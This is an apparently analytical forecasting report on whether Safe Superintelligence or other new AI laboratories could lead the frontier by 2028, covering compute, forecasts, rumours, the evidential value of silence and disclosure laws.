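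The two studies seem to point in opposite directions, but the Transformer fits both of them. Its inventors trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations by Barnett's count. The 2023 budget at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain is more than 300 times larger. So a small team could afford to discover the Transformer, but a company needed a great deal more money to get most of the benefit. (Google, whose researchers invented it, did not lead the next stage. OpenAI did.)

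Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) summarises Sutskever's view that AI has moved from an "age of scaling", when more data and chips were enough, to an "age of research", when progress depends on new ideas. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he noted that AlexNet had needed only two graphics chips. He also argued that the largest companies spend much of their computing power on serving customers, so SSI's disadvantage in research is smaller than their total computing power suggests. Barnett's numbers support this point, since a laboratory with SSI's resources can run experiments as large as those behind most of the known innovations.

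But Sutskever acknowledged in the same interview that more computing power helps a developer build the very best system, particularly when everyone is using the same approach. The running question requires the very best system. He also has an obvious interest in the claim, and his own company accepted a deal for ten times more computing power to scale up its research.

In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models are the wrong route to superintelligence, and that a fairly simple learning method, more like the human brain's, has yet to be found. He expects this method to need little computing power. He guesses that once it does anything impressive, researchers might need only 0 to 30 more person-years to reach superintelligence. SSI's staff would put in 30 person-years in about seven months.

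Byrnes's best evidence is the brain, which learns from far less text than a language model and runs on about 20 watts. Bogaart and colleagues reported in July 2026 that results on Epoch AI's EBR-bench, which uses a complicated board game, suggest that current AI systems struggle to learn from experience. SSI says it is working on neglected aspects of how the brain functions, so its research is at least in the area Byrnes has in mind.

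The usual reply is that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years preparing the brain to learn quickly, so a person's short childhood understates the resources the method needs. Researchers have also taken inspiration from the brain for decades, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's brain-like design contributed little to its score. Gundlach and colleagues' results cannot settle the matter, because they compared only designs for language models and Byrnes expects something other than a language model. For this report's purpose, his case is weaker on timing, because even someone who thinks he is right has no particular reason to expect the discovery in the next thirteen months.

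Chinese developers provide a more practical test of how far a laboratory can get with less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, and that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking four months later. Moonshot's model scored only one point lower on the ECI with about 1/120 of the training computation. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. A laboratory can therefore follow the leaders closely with much less computation, although none of these lower-compute models has taken first place.

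### How quickly the leaders could copy a new method

Leading laboratories can copy an idea even when its inventor publishes very little. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek put a reasoning model online ten weeks later. Anthropic released one in February 2025, and by the end of March Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had surpassed o1's record score, according to Epoch AI's dates and scores.

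Copying at that speed would not prevent a Yes on the running question, because an outsider has to lead for only a day. It would matter much more to an investor, or to a government worried about who controls the technology. The danger to SSI on the running question is that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google already has the same idea when SSI releases its model. SSI's secrecy protects it from rivals learning the idea from somebody who left SSI, but those companies employ thousands of researchers and might have found it independently.

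Secrecy also deprives a lab of outside help in testing and improving its method, a disadvantage that is rarely discussed. After Google's researchers published the Transformer, other people tested and improved it. SSI's 50 staff have to find all the flaws in their method themselves, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the flaws and benefits will not appear until the expensive training run.

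### What six neolabs can afford

FutureSearch made the same four forecasts for each of six neolabs. They include Ineffable Intelligence, the company of David Silver, who led AlphaGo at DeepMind. Each cell gives a median and then a range:

| Laboratory | Computing power, end of 2028 (gigawatts) | Total capital raised by end of 2028 | Senior hires from the big three by August 2027 | First frontier model |
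|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 0.29 (0.06 to 1.09) | $12.5bn ($8bn to $34bn) | 3 (2 to 7) | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.6) | $7.6bn ($3bn to $18bn) | 14 (2 to 31) | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) |
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 (0.15 to 1.8) | $8.8bn ($2bn to $25bn) | 6 (3 to 12) | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 (0.025 to 0.75) | $4.5bn ($1.1bn to $15bn) | 7 (4 to 14) | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) |
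| Discovery Loop | 0.21 (0.01 to 1.15) | $6.5bn ($0.8bn to $30bn) | 12 (6 to 26) | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) |
| AMI Labs | 0.028 (0.003 to 0.21) | $2.6bn ($1bn to $9bn) | 2 (0 to 5) | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) |

"Frontier" again means the top five, not first place.

Each of Nvidia's current GB300 chips draws very roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so SSI's 0.29 gigawatts would run about 140,000 of them, or roughly 2,800 for each of its 50 staff. SSI's power would be about a thirtieth of the ten gigawatts that OpenAI plans for its Stargate data centres, and Thinking Machines, which has the highest median, would have about a tenth of that total.

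The forecast dates do not closely follow computing power. Thinking Machines has three times SSI's median computing power but is forecast to reach the top five nine months later. The dates follow staffing even less closely. SSI has the earliest date but the second-lowest number of hires, with only two people publicly identifiable as former senior staff of the big three. Ranking the programmes by capital gives nearly the same order as the forecast dates, with two neighbouring pairs swapped.

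A forecaster should not adjust upward separately for SSI's money, chips and staff and then multiply the adjustments, because the money pays for the chips and staff. Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying the gains from individual algorithmic improvements also overstated their combined effect, predicting a 21.7-fold gain when the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

Reflection's computing power is another uncertain input. FutureSearch describes a lease at $150 million a month that either side can end on 90 days' notice. Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) reports contracts with SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius that reserve chips until 2029 and are worth more than $7 billion in total. Both reports could be accurate if the total includes months that the parties can still cancel. A forecaster who read only one report would judge Reflection's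 position very differently depending on which one it was.

The ranges appear to run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, since FutureSearch labels some of the endpoints that way. If so, FutureSearch gives SSI a 10 per cent chance of a top-five model by November 2027, and perhaps 11 per cent by the end of that year. The other five each have less than a 10 per cent chance.

An earlier FutureSearch run, apparently from around the time of the August launch rumour, put SSI's median at early 2029 instead of April 2031. It was cautious because SSI has to move from Google's chips to Nvidia's, its rivals learn from enormous numbers of users, and the top scores keep rising, but these reasons would support the later date equally well. Between the two runs, the rumoured launch did not happen and the leaders improved quickly, but neither seems to justify moving the median by two years. If the earlier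 run had the same proportional spread below its median as the later run, it would have given SSI about a 27 per cent chance by the end of 2027. The actual figure was probably lower, because its early dates were deliberately conservative. Still, two runs of the same system on nearly the same facts could easily differ by a factor of two in the probability by the end of 2027, which is the part of the forecast that matters here.

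### How new laboratories' first models have ranked

A reference class of new laboratories gives a check that does not depend on FutureSearch:

| Developer | Founded | First model | Standing at release | First in or near the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | Second to GPT-4 | At once, about two years after founding |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok-1, November 2023 | Behind GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 | Early 2025, about two years |
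| Moonshot AI | March 2023 | Kimi, October 2023 | No comparable ranking | November 2025, 32 months |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | A small model, not aimed at the top | February 2024 by its own tests, ten months |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | DeepSeek Coder, November 2023 | A specialised coding model | January 2025, 18 months |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | Beam 1.0, October 2026 | 24 points below fifth place | Not yet |
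| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 | Thirteenth | Not yet |

The answers depend partly on who does the ranking. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) put xAI at the front with OpenAI and Google, and xAI's Grok 4 was level with OpenAI's o3 on one edition of the ECI that July. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025) reported that Moonshot's model came second on the Artificial Analysis index, but at least seven earlier models scored higher than it on the ECI. Mistral's claim to second place among models that developers could buy access to was based on a single test, and the company soon fell back.

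Reaching the top five was also easier in 2023, when few companies had a serious language model. The two newest laboratories in the table had far more money before their first release than Mistral or DeepSeek did, but their models ranked lower.

Reflection's case is the more discouraging of the two. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that the company ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 GB300 chips, and that scores were still rising when it stopped. By Reflection's own figures, which nobody had independently checked when they were announced, Beam scored 44.4 on a software engineering test, compared with 74.2 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Reflection was already training a successor.

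Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate part of Inkling's training data, The Decoder reported. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) ranked Inkling first among open-weight models from American laboratories, but it was about 20 points behind the leaders. Thinking Machines also said that Inkling was not the strongest model available.

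None of the seven took first place with its first model. The rule of succession puts the chance that an eighth would do so at 11 per cent (1/9), and the Jeffreys prior puts it at 6 per cent. The sample is small, and it leaves out companies that disappeared before they could compete. Inflection AI and Adept, both founded in 2022 by well-known researchers, lost their leaders and most of their staff to Microsoft and Amazon in 2024. Counting them would lower both estimates and make the times in the last column look less typical.

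Unlike the others, SSI plans to wait before releasing a model. This helps its chances, because its first public model may correspond to another laboratory's third or fourth. SSI will be three and a half years old at the end of 2027, which is not too young to lead, since Anthropic took first place in early 2024, about three years after its founding. But by then Anthropic had spent a year improving a public model, and it only had to overtake GPT-4.

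### A low, middle and high case for Safe Superintelligence

The figures below are judgements, and other forecasters could defend different ones. Each is conditional on success in the rows above it:

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works at small scale | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| It still works at large scale | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| SSI finishes a large training run in time | 30% | 40% | 50% |
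| The model beats every rival's public model | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Epoch AI can score it before 2028 | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| All five | 0.2% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

SSI probably has something that works at small scale. Sutskever says so, and Nvidia invested after seeing the research, though both have reasons to be enthusiastic. SSI is less likely to have something that works at large scale, because most of the improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested were worth less than a factor of two. A rival with ten times as much computing power would not notice a disadvantage of that size. The high case gives more weight to Byrnes and to the possibility that SSI has found a method whose benefits grow with scale.

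The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* says the deal should multiply SSI's computing power by ten within a year, or by about July 2027. That would leave SSI only five months to get the new system working, train a large model, test it and release it. SSI could start earlier on part of the hardware, and the delay wouldn't matter if its method needed little computing power.

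The score to beat will also be higher by the end of 2027. It will be near 190 if the record rises by 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5.2's 174, or about 185 if Fable 5.2 was merely early and the record returns to the path it was on in September 2026. The 30 per cent in the middle case would therefore be generous for an ordinary newcomer, since Inkling started about 20 points behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index. It is reasonable only because the table starts from the assumption that a new method works at large scale.

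Multiplying five low guesses, or five high ones, makes the range too wide, because SSI is unlikely to have bad luck, or good luck, at every step. Two other calculations help to check the middle of the range. The first starts with FutureSearch's 11 per cent chance of a top-five model. If such a model has a one-in-four chance of also being the best, and Epoch AI has an even chance of scoring it in time, the result is 1.4 per cent. The second uses the reference class. FutureSearch's forecasts imply a chance of about 30 per cent that SSI's first release by the end of 2028 is a model outsiders can use. If half of that chance falls before 2028, and such a model has a 6 to 11 per cent chance of taking first place, the result is 0.9 to 1.7 per cent.

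The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the three estimates use FutureSearch's numbers, and anybody who has just calculated 1.4 per cent will be tempted to choose steps that multiply to about the same figure. It does show that the middle case has not shrunk to almost nothing merely because it has five factors.

The three cases multiply the average outsider's starting figure of 1 per cent by about 0.2, 1 and 4. In the middle case, SSI's chance is about the same as an average outsider's, because its money and founder roughly offset its late start and its reluctance to release anything. The second version of the running question admits unreleased models, so the last row of the table no longer requires a public score. The first four rows of the middle case multiply to 2.2 per cent, but the evidence would still have to come out by the end of 2028, so the answer is probably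 between 1 and 2 per cent.

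## Updating on silence, rumours and leaks

The estimate of about 1 per cent for SSI rests mostly on its money, staff and method. Outsiders can also apply Bayes' rule to more than two years of silence from SSI and to a rumour in August 2026 that it was about to launch a model.

SSI would probably have been silent whether its research was going well or badly, so its silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Fortune (2024) reported the founders' pledge that there would be "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", and two years without a product is roughly what they promised.

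Silence cannot be very strong evidence of a breakthrough at a neolab, because so many neolabs are silent. If half of the laboratories without a breakthrough publish nothing, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 2, even if every laboratory with a breakthrough also publishes nothing. Singh reports that slightly under half of The Economist's 29 neolabs have no public code. Few of those can have had a breakthrough, so the likelihood ratio for having no public code cannot be much more than 2. It could raise a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough to about 2 per cent at most.

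### When a laboratory stops publishing

Silence is stronger evidence when a laboratory used to publish. Suppose a laboratory has published one paper a month on average, at random times, and then publishes nothing for six months. The probability of such a gap by chance is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25 per cent, so something has almost certainly changed. But the cause could be mundane, such as a lawyer's objection or a decision by managers that the papers were helping competitors. If 10 per cent of laboratories without a discovery go quiet for reasons like these, and 50 per cent of those with a discovery go quiet, the likelihood ratio in favour of a discovery is 5.

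Routine reasons for silence have become more common in AI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some generative AI papers by six months for competitive reasons. A gap in its publications after that date is therefore weaker evidence of an unannounced breakthrough than the same gap would have been in 2020.

Georgy Flyorov made the best-known inference from a sudden silence. In 1940 he and another Soviet physicist, Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and they published a note on the discovery in the American journal *Physical Review*. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, Flyorov went to the university library there to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission and that the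 leading people in the field had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

Flyorov was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to withhold their papers on fission. His evidence was strong because fission had been a busy subject, with around a hundred papers in 1939 alone, and because the silence was specific to fission. War work on radar had also taken many physicists away from their usual research, but that would have reduced the number of papers across much of physics.

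However, the missing papers showed only that the Americans thought fission was worth hiding, not how far the work had got. Flyorov wrote his letter before anyone had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago first did that December. (The letter was not Stalin's only source, since Soviet spies had obtained British reports on the bomb in 1941.) If several AI companies suddenly stopped publishing on one topic, a forecaster could likewise infer that they considered it valuable, but should be slower to infer that any of them had succeeded.

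A few years later the Americans had to judge a programme that had been secret from the start. In 1948 and again in July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the Soviet Union could not have an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably have one in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA repeated its estimated dates in a memorandum of 20 September, three weeks after the test. By then an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the explosion over the North Pacific.

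Soviet silence was uninformative because the government would have hidden a fast programme and a slow one equally well. The analysts therefore had to rely on assumptions, such as how much uranium ore the country could obtain, which led them to underestimate Soviet progress. Missing the most probable date by four years was perhaps forgivable. Giving an "earliest possible" date was a worse mistake, because they could not infer one from silence. A forecaster who knows nothing technical about SSI should be similarly reluctant to call a launch before 2028 impossible.

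### The rumour of August 2026

In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Atreides is an SSI investor, according to the Israeli business newspaper Globes, so Baker was in a position to know, but he also stood to gain from excitement about the company.

On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just received access to a new model, which he did not name, and that it would be the most important release of the year. Later that day the AI commentator Andrew Curran passed on a rumour, which he described as unverified, that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. The next morning *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026),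 an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, linked the two posts and concluded that they pointed to SSI. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in the company, and Sutskever had talked publicly about continual learning.

By 26 August the story had become more detailed, although SSI had said nothing. Globes reported that SSI would launch its model "by early next week". This was presumably a restatement of Baker's "August", since the following Monday was 31 August. Globes also described a post by an unnamed Toronto researcher who claimed to have used a remarkable model from an anonymous company, and reported that some experts believed SSI had already launched in secret. It also explained how SSI had apparently enabled a model to change its own weights while reading a document.

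August ended without a launch from SSI. In mid-November FutureSearch found that SSI had posted nothing on its updates page since the Nvidia announcement in July. Casado may have been writing about another company's model, such as GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September and would have fit his description just as well.

Treating each of these reports as independent evidence would have led to a bad forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 16 per cent chance of a release in 2026, multiplies the odds by 3.2 for Baker's statement, and then doubles them three more times, for Casado, Curran and the press. The result is 83 per cent. If the later reports only repeated Baker's claim, or concerned another model, the forecaster should have stopped at 38 per cent.

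FutureSearch advises people who follow SSI to "watch the tone of the reporting, not the launch page". That advice would have misled them in late August, when the tone of the reporting was very encouraging but the launch page was correct.

### A rule for waiting times

The starting figure of 16 per cent comes from a simple rule. If T months have passed without an event, the chance that it happens in the next t months is

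$$P(\text{event in the next } t \text{ months})=\frac{t}{T+t}$$

This is the formula that gave outsiders a 23 per cent chance when the unit of counting was months. For SSI, the event is any release or announcement of a model, product or public research demonstration:

| Date of forecast | Months of silence | Months left in 2026 | Waiting-time rule | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 26 | 5 | 16% | 38% |
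| October 2026 | 28 | 2.5 | 8% | 8% |
| 14 November 2026 | 29 | 1.5 | 5% | 5% |

A probability of 16 per cent means odds of 5 to 26, and 38 per cent means odds of 38 to 62, which are about 3.2 times higher. If FutureSearch had started from the waiting-time rule in August, it would have treated that summer's news, mainly Baker's rumour, as about 3.2 times as probable if SSI was going to release something in 2026 than if it was not. That seems reasonable for a statement by an investor who may have known the plans and had a reason to talk them up.

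The estimate therefore fell from 38 to 8 per cent for two reasons. Removing the rumour returned it to 16 per cent, and the passing of two and a half months, half of the time that remained, lowered it to 8 per cent.

FutureSearch's agents read dozens of pages to reach figures that anyone could have quickly calculated from the length of the wait alone. The two matches could easily be luck, and they do not show that the agents used this rule. But a forecaster who reads a long rationale for a 5 per cent forecast should know that the rule would have produced the same number.

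The rule relies on some strong assumptions. It treats the chance of a release as constant from month to month, although a company training a model gets closer to release over time. It initially treats every possible release rate as equally likely, including very high ones. It also depends on when the clock starts. SSI could hardly have released anything in its first six months, and starting the clock in January 2025 would raise the August figure from 16 to about 21 per cent.

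Over longer periods, the rule's forecasts differ from FutureSearch's. From mid-November 2026, the rule gives a 32 per cent chance that SSI shows something by the end of 2027 and 47 per cent by the end of 2028. FutureSearch's November forecast for the end of 2028 is 62 per cent. FutureSearch's figure is probably more accurate, because the rule does not account for the Nvidia deal, and a company that buys ten times more computing power usually puts it to use.

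### What a failed rumour leaves behind

Judging by its October figure, FutureSearch no longer gave Baker's rumour any weight. That may have been an overreaction, since software launches are often late. In October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI would release a model called Orion by December. Altman dismissed the report as fake news, but OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

In an invented example, 300 laboratories are each the subject of a rumour like Baker's, and 100 of them are planning a launch. Sixty of those launch by mid-October, 20 launch later in the year, and 20 slip into the next year. The rumour is baseless for the other 200, which follow the waiting-time rule, so about 18 of them launch by mid-October and 15 later in the year.

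Of these 300 laboratories, 113 launch by the end of the year, so in August the chance that any one of them will do so is 38 per cent, the same as FutureSearch's forecast. By mid-October, 78 have launched. Of the 222 that have not, 35 will launch before the end of the year, so the chance for each is 16 per cent, twice FutureSearch's forecast at that point.

To justify 8 per cent, a forecaster would have to think that if SSI had really planned an August launch and missed it, it was unlikely to launch before 2027. A decent argument for that view was that SSI might well wait for its new hardware. The company expected the tenfold increase in its computing power to take up to a year, as Dina reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), so a model launched in August would have come almost entirely from the old hardware. By the same reasoning, the Nvidia deal was slight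 evidence against the August rumour, though 机器之心 treated both as signs that SSI was speeding up.

Even if the rumour had been true, it would also have had only a modest effect on the running question. At the height of the speculation, the AI consultant Uri Eliabayev told Globes that SSI's model would not necessarily be better than those of Anthropic or OpenAI. He expected a lean model that improved as people used it. Such a model could be important and still get a mediocre score on the ECI, because benchmarks mostly test what a model can do at release.

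### When did Sutskever talk to Dwarkesh Patel?

Sutskever told Patel in an interview that even a "straight shot" at superintelligence, with no products along the way, would involve releasing it gradually. FutureSearch's article dates the interview to July 2026, just before Baker's statement, but its page for the 2026 question dates it to late 2025, and 机器之心 gives November 2025.

The November 2025 date for the interview is correct. A trader discussed the interview, with that date, on Manifold's prediction market *SSI/Ilya ship an AI before July 2026?*, which closed on 30 June 2026, before anyone could have cited a July interview there.

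The error matters because it changes the order of events. Sutskever softened his position about eight months before he signed the Nvidia deal, so forecasters had already had plenty of time to take his remark into account. Traders on Manifold knew about it and still put the chance of a release before July at only 10 per cent. If he had made the remark in July 2026, the same month as the deal, then the remark, the deal and the launch rumour in August would have looked like preparation for a release.

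### Q*, Strawberry and the rumours people forget

Some rumours precede a real advance. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a discovery called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems. A source told The Verge that the board had never received such a warning. A week later Altman, who was back in charge, would not discuss what he called an "unfortunate leak".

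In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was developing a way to improve its models' reasoning under the name Strawberry, previously known as Q*. Its reporters had seen an internal document. In late August The Information reported that a launch could come that autumn. OpenAI released o1-preview, which was a large step up on the ECI, on 12 September, almost ten months after the first public report of the project.

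These reports were better evidence than the SSI rumour because the information came from inside the company, it described a particular ability, and later reporting added a document. OpenAI also released models regularly, so a real advance had a good chance of becoming a product. But someone who believed everything in the first reports would have expected too much, because some of the staff involved reportedly feared that Q* could threaten humanity.

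Sutskever connects the two cases. According to the joint announcement that NVIDIA published, he led the research that resulted in reasoning models such as o1. This is a reason to take rumours about his new company, SSI, more seriously than rumours about most start-ups, although the claim appears in SSI's description of itself.

People remember the Q* rumour because it turned out to be real, but fewer remember an entrepreneur's claim in March 2023 that GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to reach AGI. GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025. To judge how reliable rumours are, a forecaster has to record them when they appear, with the source, the claim and the deadline, and then check all of them.

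The record also has to include cases without a rumour. Suppose a forecaster follows ten laboratories for ten quarters, giving 100 cases. There was a major launch in 20 of them, and a rumour preceded 12 of the launches. Of the 80 cases without a launch, 16 also had a rumour. The likelihood ratio for a rumour is 12/20 divided by 16/80, or 3. A forecaster who recorded only the 12 rumours that preceded launches could not calculate this ratio.

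### Signals that are harder to fake

Rumours are easy to start, so it is better to look for evidence that would be expensive to produce if the claim were false. Buildings and electricity supplies are the hardest to fake. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, flew over xAI's data centre in Memphis and photographed 35 gas turbines, although the company had applied for permits for only 15. The photographs showed that xAI had more power available than its permit applications suggested.

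Overhead images show how much computing a site can support, but not what a company is training there. They are of little use for SSI, which has mostly rented Google's chips, because they don't show who a data centre's customers are.

Chip orders come next, if the company is spending its own money. In March 2026 Thinking Machines committed to using at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems from early 2027. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) took this as a sign that the company intended to compete with the largest laboratories. But Nvidia announced a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines at the same time, so some of Thinking Machines' money came from Nvidia.

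The order is good evidence of Thinking Machines' ambition, but its size also makes it weaker evidence that the chips will arrive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion, while FutureSearch's median forecast is that Thinking Machines will have raised $8.8 billion in total by the end of 2028. The company can spread the cost by renting, but it will probably need a lot of money that it hasn't yet raised.

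Hiring and departures are also fairly hard to fake, because people stake their careers on them. Jeff Dean and his co-founders gave up senior posts at Google to start Discovery Loop, and CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that the founding team has grown to 43 people. The founders' decision to leave shows that they believed in the plan, but they made it before trying the plan, so it doesn't show that the plan works.

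People who leave a secretive laboratory are more informative, because they have seen the research. Daniel Gross was SSI's chief executive when he went to Meta in mid-2025. If he had thought that SSI was about to build a superintelligence, he would have had good reasons to stay. Suppose 10 per cent of chief executives would leave a laboratory in that position and 20 per cent would leave an ordinary one, given how much Meta was offering researchers that summer. The likelihood ratio is then one half, so his departure halves the odds that SSI was close to superintelligence. Sutskever's refusal to sell the company to Meta raises those odds, but founders turn down offers for many reasons, and he had started SSI to avoid commercial pressure.

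An investor's access to the research is harder to weigh. Nvidia looked at SSI's secret work before it invested in July 2026, and it employs people who can tell good research from bad. However, Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* shows that Nvidia already owned part of the company in April 2025. Nvidia was also selling SSI chips, and The Decoder points out that the deal helped it fend off Google as a rival supplier. Four months before the July deal, Nvidia had backed Thinking Machines, whose first model came thirteenth. Because Nvidia backs so many laboratories, its investment in SSI gives outsiders little evidence about SSI's research.

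Nvidia's endorsement also became stronger as people repeated it. SiliconANGLE wrote that Nvidia had credited SSI with several significant research milestones, but the announcement contains no such claim. FutureSearch, on its page about when neolabs will reach the frontier, correctly warns that Nvidia is not an independent judge. But it also attributes to Nvidia the statement that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up", which Sutskever said about his own company.

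Statements by people with a stake in the result are the easiest signals to produce. According to CNA, Discovery Loop told the press in December 2026 that it had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents work on its models and infrastructure. The claim may be true and impressive, but an outsider cannot learn much from the number because a loop could bring a large improvement or none.

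None of this moves the estimate for SSI far from 1 per cent. The middle case already includes the new chips and Nvidia's look at the research, so raising the estimate for either would count it twice. Gross's departure and the failed rumour are reasons to lower the estimate slightly, but the uncertainty in the other steps is much larger than either effect.

### Disclosure laws and laboratories without revenue

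A government could replace some of this guesswork by requiring laboratories to disclose what they have. But the laws in force or about to take effect in late 2026 mostly apply to companies that earn a lot of money or release a model, and SSI has done neither.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Those companies must publish a safety framework and send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. SSI, which has an office in Palo Alto, would be exempt from both duties at its current revenue, however large its models became.

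A frontier developer below the revenue threshold still has some obligations in California. It must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but this gives no advance warning. It must also tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, though the state can keep those reports from the public. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers to the authorities, which may be the most useful provision for an outsider trying to learn about a silent laboratory.

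New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, but its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's. In Illinois, a bill that OpenAI supported in spring 2026 used a different test, $100 million in computing costs for training, which a company without revenue could meet. But the bill offered developers protection from some lawsuits in return for publishing safety reports, so a company that preferred secrecy could do without the protection.

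The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering SSI. It has no revenue threshold, and it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding that amount, or of learning that it will. However, the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market and exempts research and development before then. A laboratory that didn't plan to sell anything in Europe could train a model of any size without notifying the Commission.

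SSI could cross the computing thresholds fairly easily. If a current Nvidia chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ operations in 12 days and 10²⁶ in about four months. But a new method that needed very little computing power, of the kind Byrnes expects, might never reach either threshold, so the thresholds are least likely to detect the most surprising kind of breakthrough.

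## Adding up many small chances

SSI has only about a 1 per cent chance of taking first place, but it is one of a dozen or more outsiders that could. Suppose six laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of making some advance. The chance that all six miss is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 47 per cent. For a hundred laboratories with a 0.1 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or almost 10 per cent. A forecaster who rightly doubts each laboratory on a list can therefore still underestimate the chance that one of them will succeed.

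If the laboratories are not independent, their individual chances fix only a range for the total:

$$\max_i p_i\;\le\;P(\text{at least one})\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\sum_i p_i\Big)$$

For the six laboratories, the total ranges from 10 per cent if they always succeed or fail together, since six are then no better than one, to 60 per cent if no two ever succeed together. For the hundred small laboratories, the range is 0.1 to 10 per cent. Assuming independence gives a total near the top of that range, so with many tiny chances, dependence can greatly lower the total but can hardly raise it.

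### Why laboratories succeed or fail together

The most obvious link is a shared method. SSI is rumoured to be working on continual learning, and FutureSearch describes David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence as building systems that learn from experience instead of human data. If learning from experience works well, both companies' chances rise. Not all six neolabs share this link, since Reflection trains fairly conventional language models and AMI Labs models the physical world.

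A simple model has two states. With probability w the shared method works, and each of n laboratories then succeeds with probability h. Otherwise each succeeds with a lower probability l. Within each state the laboratories are independent, so

$$P(\text{at least one})=w\big[1-(1-h)^n\big]+(1-w)\big[1-(1-l)^n\big]$$

In every row of this table, each of the six laboratories has a 10 per cent chance overall:

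| Chance the method works | Each laboratory if it works | Each laboratory if it fails | At least one success | Average number of successes, if any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared method | 10% | 10% | 47% | 1.3 |
| 20% | 34% | 4% | 36% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 82% | 2% | 20% | 3.0 |

The expected number of successes is 0.6 in each row. A strong link between laboratories makes it less likely that any of them succeeds, but more likely that several succeed if one does. One laboratory's result also changes the forecast for the others. In the middle row, one confirmed success raises the probability that the method works from 20 to 68 per cent, and each other laboratory's chance of success from 10 to about 24 per cent.

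Shared staff and ideas have a similar effect. Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, studied 284 founders of neolabs in a report that Founder Park translated into Chinese in September 2026. Many of the American founders had worked at Google, OpenAI or Meta, the European founders came largely from DeepMind, and the Chinese founders had more academic backgrounds. People who trained in the same few places probably share some good ideas and some blind spots.

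Leonis Capital found that Nvidia holds shares in 34 neolabs, more than any venture capital firm does. SSI, Thinking Machines and Ineffable, three of the six neolabs, are also counting on Nvidia's next generation of chip systems. If those systems arrive six months late, all three lose much of the time they have before 2028.

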